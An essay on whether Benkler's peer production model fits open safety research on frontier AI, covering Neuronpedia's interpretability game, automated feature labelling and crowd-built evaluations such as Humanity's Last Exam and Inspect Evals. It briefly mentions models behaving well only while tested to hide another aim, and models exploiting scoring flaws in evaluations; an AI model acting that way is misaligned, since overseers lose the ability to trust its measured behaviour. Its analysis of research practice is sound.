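# Benkler's peer production as a model for open safety research on frontier AI

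## What peer production is and what safety research needs

In commons-based peer production, or peer production, many people make information goods by choosing their own tasks, without direction from managers or prices, and anyone may use the result for free. The best-known examples are the Linux operating system and Wikipedia. Yochai Benkler named this way of working in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm* (2002) and set out the conditions under which it works. He was writing about software, encyclopedias and maps of Mars. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety called the Columbia Convening, treats open models and open tools as a contribution to safety. How far Benkler's model applies to research on frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, depends on what resources that research uses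 and who controls them.

### Free software and the theory of the firm

Benkler began with free software, meaning programs whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on. By 2002 several of these programs, including Linux and Apache (which delivers web pages to browsers), rivalled the products of the largest software firms. A committee advising the US president had recommended federal support for them in September 2000. Benkler compared the recommendation to economists of the 1950s urging the government to back volunteers who wanted to build cars. Apache's success lasted, and in January 2013 it had 55 percent of web servers, against 17 percent for Microsoft, according to Benkler's later handbook chapter, *Peer Production and Cooperation*.

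Free software was a puzzle because nothing explained how its programmers chose their tasks, which a theory of organisation ought to explain above all. In a market people respond to prices, and in a firm they follow a manager. Most of these programmers did neither. Some had a boss who assigned them to the project, and some hoped for consulting work later, but a general hope of future income does not direct a programmer to one fault in one program.

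The theory came from the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why firms exist in an economy that prices are supposed to coordinate. Within a firm, a worker moves to another department because of an order, not because relative prices have changed. Coase's answer was that using the market has costs. A buyer has to find out the prices, then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. *The Institutional Structure of Production* (Coase 1991), his Nobel Prize lecture, added the costs of inspecting goods and settling disputes. Employment replaces these contracts with a single one, in which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits and the employer fills in the details later. This is especially useful when nobody can foresee what the work will require. A firm therefore takes over an activity when directing it costs less than buying it, and stops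 growing when the cost of managing one more activity outweighs the saving.

Benkler kept this comparison of costs and added a third option, peer production, which will emerge where self-selected contributors can organise an activity more cheaply than a market or a firm. Farmers' markets, car makers and volunteers who map craters can therefore coexist in one economy, each where its form of organisation is cheapest.

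### Why it might do better

Benkler argues that peer production has two advantages, both of which depend on how much people differ. The first concerns information. To pay for work or assign it, someone has to describe it in standard terms, which leave out a great deal. Benkler's example is the starting salary at law firms, which is nearly uniform even though the graduates differ widely in ability and drive. People know better than any manager what they are good at, what interests them this month and how many hours they can spare. If they pick their own tasks, the project can use that knowledge. But people also misjudge themselves, so practically every successful project has some way to filter out bad contributions.

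The other advantage is better matching of people to resources. A firm mostly combines its own staff with its own resources. Someone outside might do far more with the same material, but the firm will bring that person in only if the gain exceeds the cost of the search and the contract. Peer production removes this boundary. Benkler illustrates the effect by counting the possible combinations of two people and two resources. If the resources are datasets and each person works in a separate firm with one of them, two combinations are possible. In a common pool there are nine, because three possible teams (either person, or both) can work on three possible sets of material (either dataset, or both). Benkler did not give a general formula, but the same reasoning yields (2ⁿ − 1)(2ᵐ − 1) combinations for n people and m resources, so three people and three datasets give 49, compared with three if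 each pair stays separate. Most of these combinations will be worthless, but a larger pool is more likely to contain a very good one.

The count of combinations assumes that one person's use of a resource leaves it intact for the next person. That is true of a dataset but not of an hour on a processor, which is a rival good, meaning that one person's use makes it less available to others. Whoever takes the hour rules out every combination in which someone else would have had it. Benkler mentions only briefly that the effect "changes dramatically when the resources are rival", but this is one of the article's most important points for research that runs on expensive machines.

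### The Clickworkers example

Benkler argued that whether a project suits peer production depends on its modularity, granularity and integration, not its total cost or complexity. Modularity is how far the project can be divided into parts that people can make independently and at different times. Granularity is the size of those parts, measured by the time and effort each contribution takes. Integration means checking contributions for quality and combining the good ones into a finished product. If thirty thousand people share a project that needs thousands of hours, each needs only a slight reason to take part, whether money, enjoyment or social standing. A novel is a bad candidate because chapters by strangers seldom form a coherent book.

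Benkler's clearest example is Clickworkers, a NASA pilot study that opened in November 2000. The public used its website to mark craters in pictures of Mars. Planetary scientists count craters to estimate a surface's age, because craters accumulate after lava or water last covers it. In American Scientist's *Clickworkers on Mars*, a scientist who had measured craters by hand recalled "mind-numbing and hand-cramping work".

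Kanefsky, Barlow and Gulick's *Can Distributed Volunteers Accomplish Massive Data Analysis Tasks?* describes a task in which a volunteer clicked on four points along a crater's rim and saw a circle drawn through them. Three points define a circle, so the fourth let the software average out sloppy clicks and reject shapes that were far from round. A practice picture with seven known craters gave volunteers feedback on their accuracy.

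The work was modular because each picture stood alone, so nobody had to wait for anybody else. The parts were also tiny. According to NASA Clickworkers' *Original Pilot Study (2000-2001)*, as many as 101,000 volunteers had given 14,000 hours in 612,832 sessions by January 2002, or about eight minutes a person. Some people continued for weeks, but Kanefsky and colleagues found that one-time visitors did 37 percent of the work in the early weeks. If the project had required a full afternoon from everyone, it would have lost most of its volunteers.

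Integration was largely automatic. Many volunteers marked the same picture, and software computed a consensus from their circles. NASA Clickworkers' *Clickworkers results* (2001) reports that in ten small test regions the consensus of 200 volunteers was virtually indistinguishable from the marks of Nadine Barlow, a geologist with years of practice, and even groups of five usually came close. It also reports that as many as 32 visitors filled pictures with concentric circles, one of them for a college art assignment, in 58 sessions out of more than half a million. The other volunteers outvoted them, although nobody had programmed the site to recognise the pattern. Faint craters were a harder test. Kanefsky and colleagues looked at 317 known craters more than 30 kilometres wide in pictures that five volunteers had each seen, and at least two of the five had found 85 percent of them. For faint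 craters that ten volunteers had seen, the figure was 95 percent, but using more volunteers meant more repeated work.

The volunteers' fourteen thousand hours equal roughly seven years of full-time work, while NASA's own comparison was a scientist or graduate student working for months. The project saved paid labour, though not labour overall, by using minutes that people would otherwise have spent on something else. Its staff was one part-time software engineer, with occasional input from two scientists. The organisers could measure how good the volunteers were because Barlow had already catalogued 42,284 craters, but most research has no existing answers to check against.

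Benkler later reclassified Clickworkers as crowdsourcing in his handbook chapter. In crowdsourcing, an organiser defines the task in advance and the crowd only carries it out, whereas in peer production contributors also help decide what the problems are and how to approach them. Clickworkers still illustrates modularity, granularity and integration well, but it provides much less evidence about whether a crowd can steer research. The same objection would apply to a safety project that hands out ready-made labelling tasks.

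### Four conditions and some caveats

In the 2002 article Benkler gives four features of a networked economy that allow peer production to spread:

1. Information is nonrival, and the main material for making new information is old information, which costs society nothing to use again.
2. Physical capital is cheap and widely spread. Printing presses and film studios once decided who could publish; by 2002 a home computer could do most of the same work.
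3. Human talent is highly variable and has become the main scarce input, and people know more than anyone else about their own.
4. Communication is cheap, so that scattered people can find out what needs doing, send in their parts and assemble them.

He was careful about how much this proved. Peer production would not replace firms or markets, he wrote, and it was not always the more efficient way to produce information. He made no claim at all about ordinary economic goods such as cars. Even for information he expected some trouble: more contributors bring more coordination, more incompetence and more duplicated effort, and where a job calls for steady, standardised work, wages may simply do better. (Duplication has its uses too, since several attempts at one problem give a project something to choose from.)

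In the handbook chapter, Benkler is more explicit about equipment. He compares forms of organisation by how uncertain the problem is, how far the work depends on knowledge that people cannot easily write down, and how much concentrated capital it takes. Uncertainty and unwritten knowledge favour open exploration by many people. Expensive, concentrated capital favours managers, because somebody has to assemble, run and replace it. AI safety research seems to score high on all three, so it has reasons to favour both open exploration and management.

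Peer production does not require contributors to work for nothing. Benkler regards academic science as its most important instance, and science is older than the internet and done largely by people with salaries. Researchers choose their own projects, review one another's work and publish results that others may use and extend. They live on teaching posts and grants. Benkler calls this indirect appropriation, meaning that people give their work away but gain reputation, skills or a job from it. Free software also has many paid contributors, including IBM engineers.

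Peer production is therefore different from volunteering. It depends on who decides what to work on and who may use the result, not on whether contributors are paid. A salaried academic who picks a question about a model and publishes the answer is a peer producer. An unpaid labeller who follows a company's instructions, for a dataset that the company keeps, is a volunteer but not a peer producer. A safety project with paid staff can still fit Benkler's model if they choose their own tasks and the results stay open.

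### What interpretability and evaluation work consists of

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run, inspect and alter the model. As the model processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. Developers design the training procedure, but they do not choose what the model learns, and nobody can read what it has learned directly from the weights.

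Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. In a typical study, researchers feed a model many inputs, record its activations and look for a pattern that goes with some concept. They call such a pattern a feature when they treat it as one unit of meaning. They may then strengthen or suppress the pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes, since a pattern can accompany a behaviour without causing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the field's development in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In 2014 researchers visualised what an image-recognition network had learned and found that its early layers detected edges and its deeper ones more complex patterns. Soon afterwards others examined networks trained on text, neuron by neuron, and found some neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. By mid-2024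 sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split activations into large numbers of features, worked on models with billions of weights. An autoencoder has to be trained, so contributors now need more than the patience and careful observation that the early studies required.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals. *SafePro* (2026), for example, tests how AI agents respond to harmful requests in professional work. It specifies what counts as a safe or unsafe response to each task. A second model, the judge, reads the task, the criteria and the agent's actions, then gives a verdict and cites the passages that support it. To check the judge, the researchers had three models from different companies grade the same responses, and the three agreed on how the agents compared. This suggests that the judge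 isn't biased towards its own maker's models, but all three judges could still share an error.

Behavioural testing and interpretability compensate for each other's weaknesses. A test shows how a model behaves in the situations the testers thought of, and a model pursuing some other aim could pass by behaving well during the test. Interpretability might expose such a model, which is why many safety researchers took it up. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current interpretability methods are good enough to deal with the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

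Both kinds of work draw on six inputs. The first, ideas, suits Benkler's model best, since anyone is free to try a published method. Software suits it nearly as well. Barez and colleagues released worked code examples that reproduce key findings in the field. But companies that share little in return are also free to use such work. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) points out that the community's evaluations and tools often add value to the laboratories that train closed models.

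Labour ranges from inventing a method to grading test items. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a set of evaluations for behaviour such as deception, human annotators are instructed to read each scenario, score it separately on five dimensions and explain the lowest scores in a comment. This is closer to marking craters than to writing a novel, though it takes more judgement than marking craters does. The project also needs compute, meaning the processors, memory and running time that an experiment uses. It put 1,052 scenarios to 11 models, so somebody has to pay for 11,572 runs before anyone repeats or grades one.

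The model access that safety researchers need depends on their work. *RAIL Guard* (2026) tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through the companies' programming interfaces, which accept and return text. This is enough for many evaluations, but to record activations a researcher needs the weights or help from whoever has them. Anyone may download the weights of open-weight models, but access remains a problem for closed models.

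The last input is someone who can act on the result. If an outsider discovers a dangerous tendency in a closed model, only the company can retrain or withdraw it. Any user can repair a copy of an open-weight model, but no one can recall the copies already in circulation. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), an interview study of 14 open language-model projects, recommends that developers share safety tools and that researchers, suppliers of compute and industry form closer ties. Projects would need such ties less if their own contributors could supply all six inputs.

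Skilled people are scarce in this field and differ widely in what they notice, and a finding can reach all of them within minutes of publication. Cheap equipment and nonrival materials are harder to take for granted. A home computer was enough to mark craters, but it is not enough to train or probe a frontier model. Processor time is rival under any policy, because two experiments cannot use the same processor hour. Model weights are as nonrival as a published proof, since one person's copy takes nothing from another's, but a company can choose whether to release them. Which of Benkler's four conditions hold for safety research on frontier models, and for which parts of the work?

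## Dividing interpretability work into small tasks

Peer production needs work that many people can do separately. Researchers can study a finished AI model this way because each can take a copy and examine a different part without changing the weights. Making a model together is harder to divide, since everyone has to agree on a single set of weights. The obstacles that keep outsiders from helping to make models may therefore matter much less to interpretability researchers.

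### Making models together

In *From OSS to Open Source AI*, Ye and Zhou (2026) compared 1,428,792 software repositories (shared project folders) on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, with 1,440,527 model repositories on Hugging Face, where developers publish AI models. They counted commits (saved changes to a repository), discussion threads, and the stars or likes that users give to projects, and concluded that the GitHub projects were more than 100 times as active.

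That figure rests on means, which a few huge projects can pull far above the ordinary case:

| Per repository | GitHub mean | Hugging Face mean | GitHub median | Hugging Face median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 1,464.28 | 10.65 | 24 | 2 |
| Discussion threads | 35.94 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Stars or likes | 142.78 | 0.93 | 16 | 0 |

The mean number of commits per repository was 137 times as high on GitHub as on Hugging Face, but the median was only twelve times as high. One GitHub repository with 71.9 million commits added about 50 to GitHub's mean, nearly five times the Hugging Face mean. On both sites, at least half of the repositories had no discussion threads.

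The samples differ too. Ye and Zhou sampled GitHub repositories from a pool of 437.6 million, stratifying by star count, but they took nearly everything on Hugging Face. The median software project had 16 stars and the median model had no likes, so they were comparing software that people had noticed with many models that had attracted no attention. A fairer comparison uses the 10,000 most popular repositories on each site. These had 23.6 million commits on GitHub and 212,085 on Hugging Face, so the mean is still about a hundred times higher on GitHub. But commit counts miss much of the work behind a model, because months of training can end in one upload. An interviewee described Hugging Face as a registry for finished models, in contrast to GitHub's workshop.

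The evidence about who contributes is stronger. Ye and Zhou found that among people who had made commits to models published by organisations, 79.55 percent belonged to the publisher, 19.36 percent worked for Hugging Face, and 1.09 percent came from elsewhere. For software, they cite an earlier study in which outsiders made 56.7 percent of the commits to company-owned projects. The figures aren't directly comparable, because that study counted commits and theirs counted people, but the gap is too large to be explained by this difference alone.

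Outsiders did take part in the discussions, where only 9.01 percent of participants belonged to the publishing organisation. The topics also differed between platforms. On GitHub, 42.7 percent of threads reported bugs and 28.2 percent suggested improvements, while on Hugging Face, 40 percent were about problems with using a model and 22.3 percent were about its performance. Users were testing models and sharing what they found, but they were not changing the models.

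Ye and Zhou then interviewed ten people who had worked on both software and models. Several blamed the nature of weights. A programmer can compare two versions of a program line by line and see what a colleague changed, but two versions of a model are two enormous files of numbers. A project also cannot "assign specific layers of a transformer to independent groups", as one academic put it, because the layers of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learn together. Training depends on random starting values and many details of the computing environment, so a colleague who repeats it gets a somewhat different model. Interviewees also mentioned the cost of compute. Ye and Zhou had shown them the statistics before asking for explanations, so their agreement adds little confirmation, although their technical reasons are sound.

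Adapters are a partial exception. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that attaches to an existing model, and developers can train it without retraining the whole model. One interviewee saw adapters as an attempt to imitate modularity. Contributors can make them separately and at different times, but each adapter depends on a base model that somebody else trained.

### What changes when the model is finished

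Most of these obstacles disappear once training is over. Two people studying different parts of a model have no edits to merge, so it hardly matters that nobody can compare weights line by line. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model has the same file, even though its training may be impossible to repeat exactly. One person can therefore feed it the same text and check the activations another person reported.

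The close connection between a network's parts still makes the work hard to divide. A researcher can record a single neuron, one of the small units that make up a network, and note which texts activate it. But the neuron's effect depends on the later parts of the network that use its output. Describing when each neuron is active should therefore be much easier to divide among researchers than explaining what it contributes.

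### The Neuronpedia game

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of AI models, tried to cut this descriptive work into pieces almost as small as Clickworkers' craters. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. He soon turned it into a game that was meant to become "the Wikipedia for interpreting AI models". Players needed no technical knowledge. A round went as follows:

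1. The game presented one neuron as a puzzle, with the texts that activated it most strongly as clues.
2. The player voted for an existing explanation, such as "months of the year", or wrote a new one.
3. A language model received the new explanation and used it to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word in a set of texts.
4. Software compared the predictions with the neuron's real activations. The closer they agreed, the higher the player's score.

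In another mode, players checked explanations and earned "bones", which bought hats for their characters. There were leaderboards and pixel-art animations.

The scoring method came from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a 2023 project in which GPT-4 both wrote and scored explanations. The score is a Pearson correlation, as Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, explain. If aᵢ is the real activation at the i-th word of the sample, sᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, then

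score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²].

Predictions that rise and fall exactly with the real activations score 1, and unrelated predictions score about 0. Neuronpedia could therefore use the model's own activations to grade answers without anyone knowing the correct ones in advance.

*Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that the game collected more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. That is a good result for amateurs, but GPT-4 had not set a high standard. OpenAI had used it to explain all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, and the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000, or about one in 300, scored 0.8 or higher. Players could see the existing explanations and could skip a neuron or vote instead of writing. They presumably wrote most often where they thought they could improve on GPT-4's explanation,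 so the result is weak evidence of how they would have done on neurons picked at random.

Lin illustrated a flaw in the score with a neuron whose strongest texts contain "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat". The best explanation is "cat with a color before it", but the scoring model often gave too little weight to the surrounding words and scored "the word 'cat'" higher. A player who wanted points would learn to leave out the color. Lin planned to train a better scoring model and to use the players' judgements, but when he described the problem he had not yet connected those judgements to the scores.

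The players were unpaid, but each score cost about 24 cents, which Lin himself paid at first. He limited each player to three new explanations a day and later raised the limit to ten. One player offered to continue past the limit without automatic scores.

Lin closed the game in early 2024 under the direction of Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher. Lin says it was "catering to one facet of a specific research question", and he wanted to serve more researchers with more varied interests. By then researchers were also moving from studying single neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things, to studying the features that sparse autoencoders extract. Neuronpedia became a site where researchers could publish those features, search them and test them on new text.

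### Sixty million features

The move to features multiplied the amount of labelling. Lin reported that by March 2025 Neuronpedia held more than 60 million features and similar items from 11 models. If a person needed two minutes to read the examples and write a label for each item, labelling 60 million would take two million hours, or about 1,000 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year.

At this rate, the 14,000 hours that went into Clickworkers would have covered 420,000 features, or 0.7 percent of the collection. To cover all of it, the same number of volunteers would have had to give about 20 hours each instead of eight minutes. However small the tasks were, they would also have to be worth a person's time, and by 2024 a machine could do them at almost no cost.

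Paulo and colleagues estimated that their automated system could label a million features for $200. For each feature, the system collects 40 short passages that activate it, marks the active words and prompts Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model, to write a label. Labels based only on the passages that activate a feature most strongly tend to be clear but too narrow, while labels based on an even selection from weak to strong can be too vague to be useful.

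At the game's price of 24 cents per label, scoring 60 million labels would have cost $14.4 million, more than a thousand times as much as producing them. Paulo and colleagues therefore introduced cheaper tests. In one, called detection, a language model reads the label and sorts whole passages by whether they should activate the feature. In another, called fuzzing, it decides whether the highlighted words in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Both tests include passages that don't activate the feature, so a label that is too broad can score lower. But the label "the word 'cat'" would score lower only if the sample included a passage that mentioned a cat without giving its colour, and random passages seldom mention cats.

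Machines soon took over almost all of the labelling. The players' 10,000 explanations amount to 0.02 percent of the more than 50 million that Neuronpedia held in March 2025. A typical label on the site, "mentions of the word 'head' in various forms", is credited to the model gpt-4o-mini and a bot. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced 14 new sets of features, added in May and June 2026, all with machine-written labels. Judging by the sizes in their names, the sets contain about a million features in total. At two minutes per feature, people would have needed 17 working years to label them.

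The task itself has since begun to change. In May 2026 Anthropic released natural language autoencoders, pairs of models in which one turns activations into English and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that English. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), earlier tools such as sparse autoencoders "don't speak for themselves", meaning that somebody still has to interpret their output. When Lin and David Chanin, a researcher who trains many of the site's sparse autoencoders, fed features into the new models, they got passable labels for some of them. They admit in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin 2026) that they had no idea why it worked, and they warn that the models can confabulate.

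Neuronpedia's puzzle had much of what Benkler looks for in a task. It was independent of other tasks, took minutes and had an automatic check. Those properties also make a task easy to automate, so software may soon do the interpretability work best suited to a large crowd.

### What contributors do now

The Neuronpedia team still wants outside help, but of a different kind. In May 2026 Lin and Chanin asked for hard-to-game tests of natural language autoencoders, newly trained autoencoders for more models, improvements to the training method, and a theory of why the models can label features at all. They asked people not to paste the request into an AI model and send back its output. None of these tasks can be done in two minutes, and offering a theory requires understanding the method first.

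Some contributors have taken up the invitation. Caleb DeLeeuw trained early versions of an autoencoder for Google's small Gemma 4 E2B model on a consumer graphics processor with only 4 gigabytes of memory. Francesco Zaffino found a way to use one model's autoencoder to explain another model's features. Michael Kenney, whose day job is in the physical sciences and machine learning, applied a technique that biologists use to find recurring patterns in networks to diagrams of a model's internal steps. The Neuronpedia team suggest in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna 2026) that automated research agents are least likely to find such borrowings from other fields, which leaves people with an advantage "for now".

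Replication is easier to divide into small tasks than theory is, because each person can repeat a published experiment on a different model. Zach Goldfine built a set of replication tools with a standard format for results. His draft replication of Anthropic's research on emotion concepts used these tools on six open-weight models with one to nine billion parameters. Other people can choose another paper or model and submit their results. Work on the Jacobian lens, a method that lists the words a model seems to represent partway through its computation, can be divided in a similar way because someone has to fit the lens separately to each model. In July 2026 Neuronpedia already offered lenses for 36 models and asked people to contribute more, especially for larger models.

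Shared software makes interpretability work easier to divide. Model families arrange their internal parts differently, so a tool built for one may fail on another. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) presents a program with 34 standard points at which a researcher can read or change a model's activations, whatever the model's design. Researchers can then study different models without coordinating and still compare activations from the same points. Lin's team checked the program's output against other tools on more than 50 models and found errors in some of those tools.

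The smallest current task is contributing to Neuronpedia's *Interpretability Explorer*, a crowd-edited map of the field's papers, tools, replications and tutorials, arranged by topic. Visitors hover over a topic and add an item beneath it, which takes minutes and requires no compute. The Explorer is the part of Neuronpedia most like Wikipedia. It launched in April 2026 and was still in its test phase that autumn.

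The game was crowdsourcing by Benkler's later definition, because Lin had set the puzzle and the players filled in answers. Kenney and Goldfine chose their own problems and gave away the results, so they are peer producers in the full sense. Far fewer people do this kind of work than played the game. When Neuronpedia reported a "surge" of contributions to SAELens, a software library for training sparse autoencoders, it thanked four community members by username, along with Chanin, who maintains the library. Many of the methods featured on Neuronpedia came from company laboratories. Contributing to Neuronpedia took much more skill and time as the project moved closer to peer production.

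### Tasks that resist division

The game's players could not have decided whether neurons were the right thing to explain. Lin had listed this doubt among the ways the project might fail, and researchers who tried the game in 2023 raised it almost at once. One argued that two neurons might respond to similar words yet play completely different roles in the network. More players would have produced more explanations but done little to settle the matter. People can debate a research question in public, as they did in the comments on Lin's announcement, but they cannot split it into thousands of parts and add up the answers.

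Inventing a method is also hard to split, though many people can work on their own complete ideas at the same time. Testing a new method is easier to divide. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes how outsiders compared the Jacobian lens with an older method, the logit lens, on two small models. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers they tested in one model and at 22 of 23 in the other. GPT-2 is old and small by current standards, so this is weak evidence about larger models, but it shows where the method may fail, and other people can run the same test on other models.

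A good benchmark can let machines do part of the inventing by search. Chanin built a set of 16,000 artificial features whose true values are known, so anyone can measure how well a sparse autoencoder recovers them. He then had Claude try, without supervision, to improve autoencoders on that measure. Such a search is possible only because the true values are known in advance, and a design that recovers artificial features well may still do badly on real ones.

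Judging whether an explanation is true of the whole model is harder than it looks, even for one neuron. In the usual human study, raters see the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and say whether the explanation fits. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, argue that this tests only half of the claim. For example, if a neuron in an image model responds only to poodles and the explanation is "dogs", raters will approve it because every image they see contains a dog. They never see the images of other dogs that leave the neuron inactive.

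Fully checking one explanation of one neuron would require ratings for every image in the dataset, which Oikarinen and colleagues estimate would cost about $600 with three raters. Their paid raters were also wrong about 13 percent of the time. If a concept appears in one image out of 1,000, a rater with that error rate will mark about 130 of the others as containing it, far outnumbering the one image that does.

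They reduced the cost in two ways. First, they favoured images where a strong activation coincided with a cheap image model's prediction that the concept was present, rather than choosing images at random, and weighted the answers to correct for this selection. That cut the number of ratings about thirtyfold. Second, they combined the raters' votes with the prior probability that the concept was present. If the prior is 1 percent and two of three raters say yes, a majority vote accepts the concept, but by Bayes' rule, with raters wrong 13 percent of the time, the probability that it is present is only about 6 percent. If all three say yes, the probability is 75 percent. Combining votes this way saved roughly another factor of five, and the two methods together cut the study's cost from $108,000 to $720.

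People can therefore check explanations in small pieces if someone has carefully designed the sampling and statistics, but the cost keeps them from checking very many. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the final version of the study, gives a budget of about $2.20 for each pair of neuron and explanation, using three raters and 180 images, with an expected error of 20 to 25 percent in the resulting correlation. At that price, having people check 60 million labels would cost $132 million, while having a machine write them costs $12,000.

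A researcher can describe perfectly when a neuron is active without knowing what it does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. It might make the model begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. Paulo and colleagues found the reverse, a feature that makes a model produce words related to reputation but follows no simple pattern in the text the model reads. To tell such possibilities apart, a researcher has to change the activation and watch the output, then trace the effect through later layers, where it acts on features that other people may have labelled separately. A comment on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* similarly distinguishes finding what a model represents from working out how the model computes it.

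A high score does not guarantee that an explanation holds outside the texts used to test it. OpenAI warned that its explanations describe correlations and could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Behavioural tests have the same weakness, because they cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

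## Building and running evaluations with many contributors

More people can think of more situations to test, which is the best argument for building evaluations with a crowd. The work is also easier to divide than the work of explaining a neural network, because a test question about chemistry doesn't depend on one about law. But somebody has to decide what to measure, write a scorer (the rule or program that marks the answers), run the model, check the transcripts of what it did and interpret the score.

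| Step | Can outsiders do it in small, independent pieces? |
|---|---|
| Decide what to measure | Partly. Anyone can propose a topic, but a small group has to settle what the whole test is for. |
| Write tasks | Yes. Each task stands alone. |
| Write the scorer | Yes, one task at a time, as long as everyone follows the same conventions. |
| Run the model | The runs are independent, but they cost money and need identical settings. |
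| Check the transcripts | Yes, one at a time, if whoever ran the model publishes them. |
| Interpret the score | Rarely. It takes knowledge of the tasks, the scorer and the settings together. |

### Crowd-written tests

BIG-bench, a test of language models that Google researchers organised and published in 2022, was an early success at dividing the writing of an evaluation among many contributors. It had 204 tasks by 450 authors from 132 institutions. Contributors proposed tasks on GitHub, where reviewers discussed them publicly, and contributors whose tasks were accepted became co-authors of the paper. BIG-bench drew hundreds of people, compared with a hundred thousand for Clickworkers, because each task was a small research project rather than a few clicks.

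The LM Evaluation Harness has lasted longer because it supplies the conventions. EleutherAI, a grassroots research group, built it as a shared program for running many tests on many models, and *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* counts it among the field's community-led projects. To add a test, a contributor mostly writes a short file that names the dataset, the wording of the prompt and the scoring rule. Small differences in that file can change a model's score substantially. In 2023, engineers at Hugging Face compared three versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and found that the open-weight model LLaMA 65B scored about 64 percent on two of them and 49 percent on the harness's version. The original version compared the model's probabilities for the letters A to D, while the harness at that time compared its probabilities for complete answers.

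*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that offered contributors prize money and the chance to become co-authors. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, ran it to collect expert questions that the best models could not answer. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, and prizes totaled $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Software first put every draft question to several leading models and rejected it if they answered correctly. About 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 questions that the models failed. After two rounds of expert review, 2,500 of these went into the public exam and others into a private set.

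A question whose official answer is wrong will nearly always pass the model filter, because a model that answers correctly will not match the official answer. If 5 percent of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answers and all of these passed, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that got through, or 27 percent. The prizes increased this risk because they rewarded people for questions that models got wrong, whatever the reason.

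The human reviewers were supposed to remove such questions, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools, compared the chemistry and biology answers with published literature and judged about 29 percent incorrect or misleading. The organisers then checked questions of this kind and put the figure at 18 percent.

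*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later audit by a team mostly from the Chinese company Alibaba, covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts examined each question, several models tried it eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions as released. Two independent teams proposed repairs for the faulty ones, which fixed 1,143, and 689 remained uncertain. Some repairs corrected unclear wording or notation rather than a wrong answer. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions that had originally contained an error in the problem or the answer. Part of the gain may come from corrections that favoured answers models tend to give, because models also helped to find the errors. Each uncertain question is labelled with the expertise it needs, which makes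 these questions suitable for outsiders to take on one by one.

A thousand people could write the exam in small pieces, but checking each question took much more work than the contest had allowed for.

### How Inspect Evals changed its rules

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs its evaluations with Inspect, free software that gives every test the same structure and confines AI agents to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Inspect Evals is a public collection of tests for Inspect. Before that, organisations kept their own versions of the same benchmarks, which UK AISI blamed for duplicated work and a lack of peer review. It invited outsiders to contribute, and more than a dozen people soon had evaluations in the collection. By May 2026 there were over 120.

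At first a contributor submitted the code of an evaluation, and the maintainers reviewed, tested and adopted it. *Inspect Evals*, a funding request by Arcadia Impact, the non-profit that maintained the collection, describes a shortage of engineering time in autumn 2025. Arcadia needed at least 68 hours to answer contributors within a few days and expected to have fewer than 45. It had asked UK AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff and got funding for 1.2. Users at UK AISI and its American counterpart distrusted some of the evaluations enough to repeat the quality checks themselves. Some tests crashed, some had badly configured tools, and in others models exploited flaws in the scoring without anyone noticing.

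On 8 May 2026 Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that thorough checks created too much friction for contributors, while users wanted tests they could rely on. Keeping every test in one package also caused conflicts between the versions of other software they required. Contributors now keep their code in their own public repository and submit a short file pointing to one exact version of it. The current rules, as Inspect Evals sets them out, work like this:

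1. A submission may add at most ten evaluations.
2. Software checks that the repository is public, that the exact version exists and that no other entry has the same name.
3. Claude reads the code to see whether the tasks can run and match their description. It also looks for security hazards such as password theft or hidden cryptocurrency mining.
4. A maintainer may overrule Claude's objections but not the software's.

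The guidelines on whether an evaluation is valid and soundly scored are now only advice. An evaluation can pass every check and still fail to measure what its author intended. Outsiders may also repair older evaluations. For these repairs, Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* still requires tests of any substantial change and human review of AI-written code.

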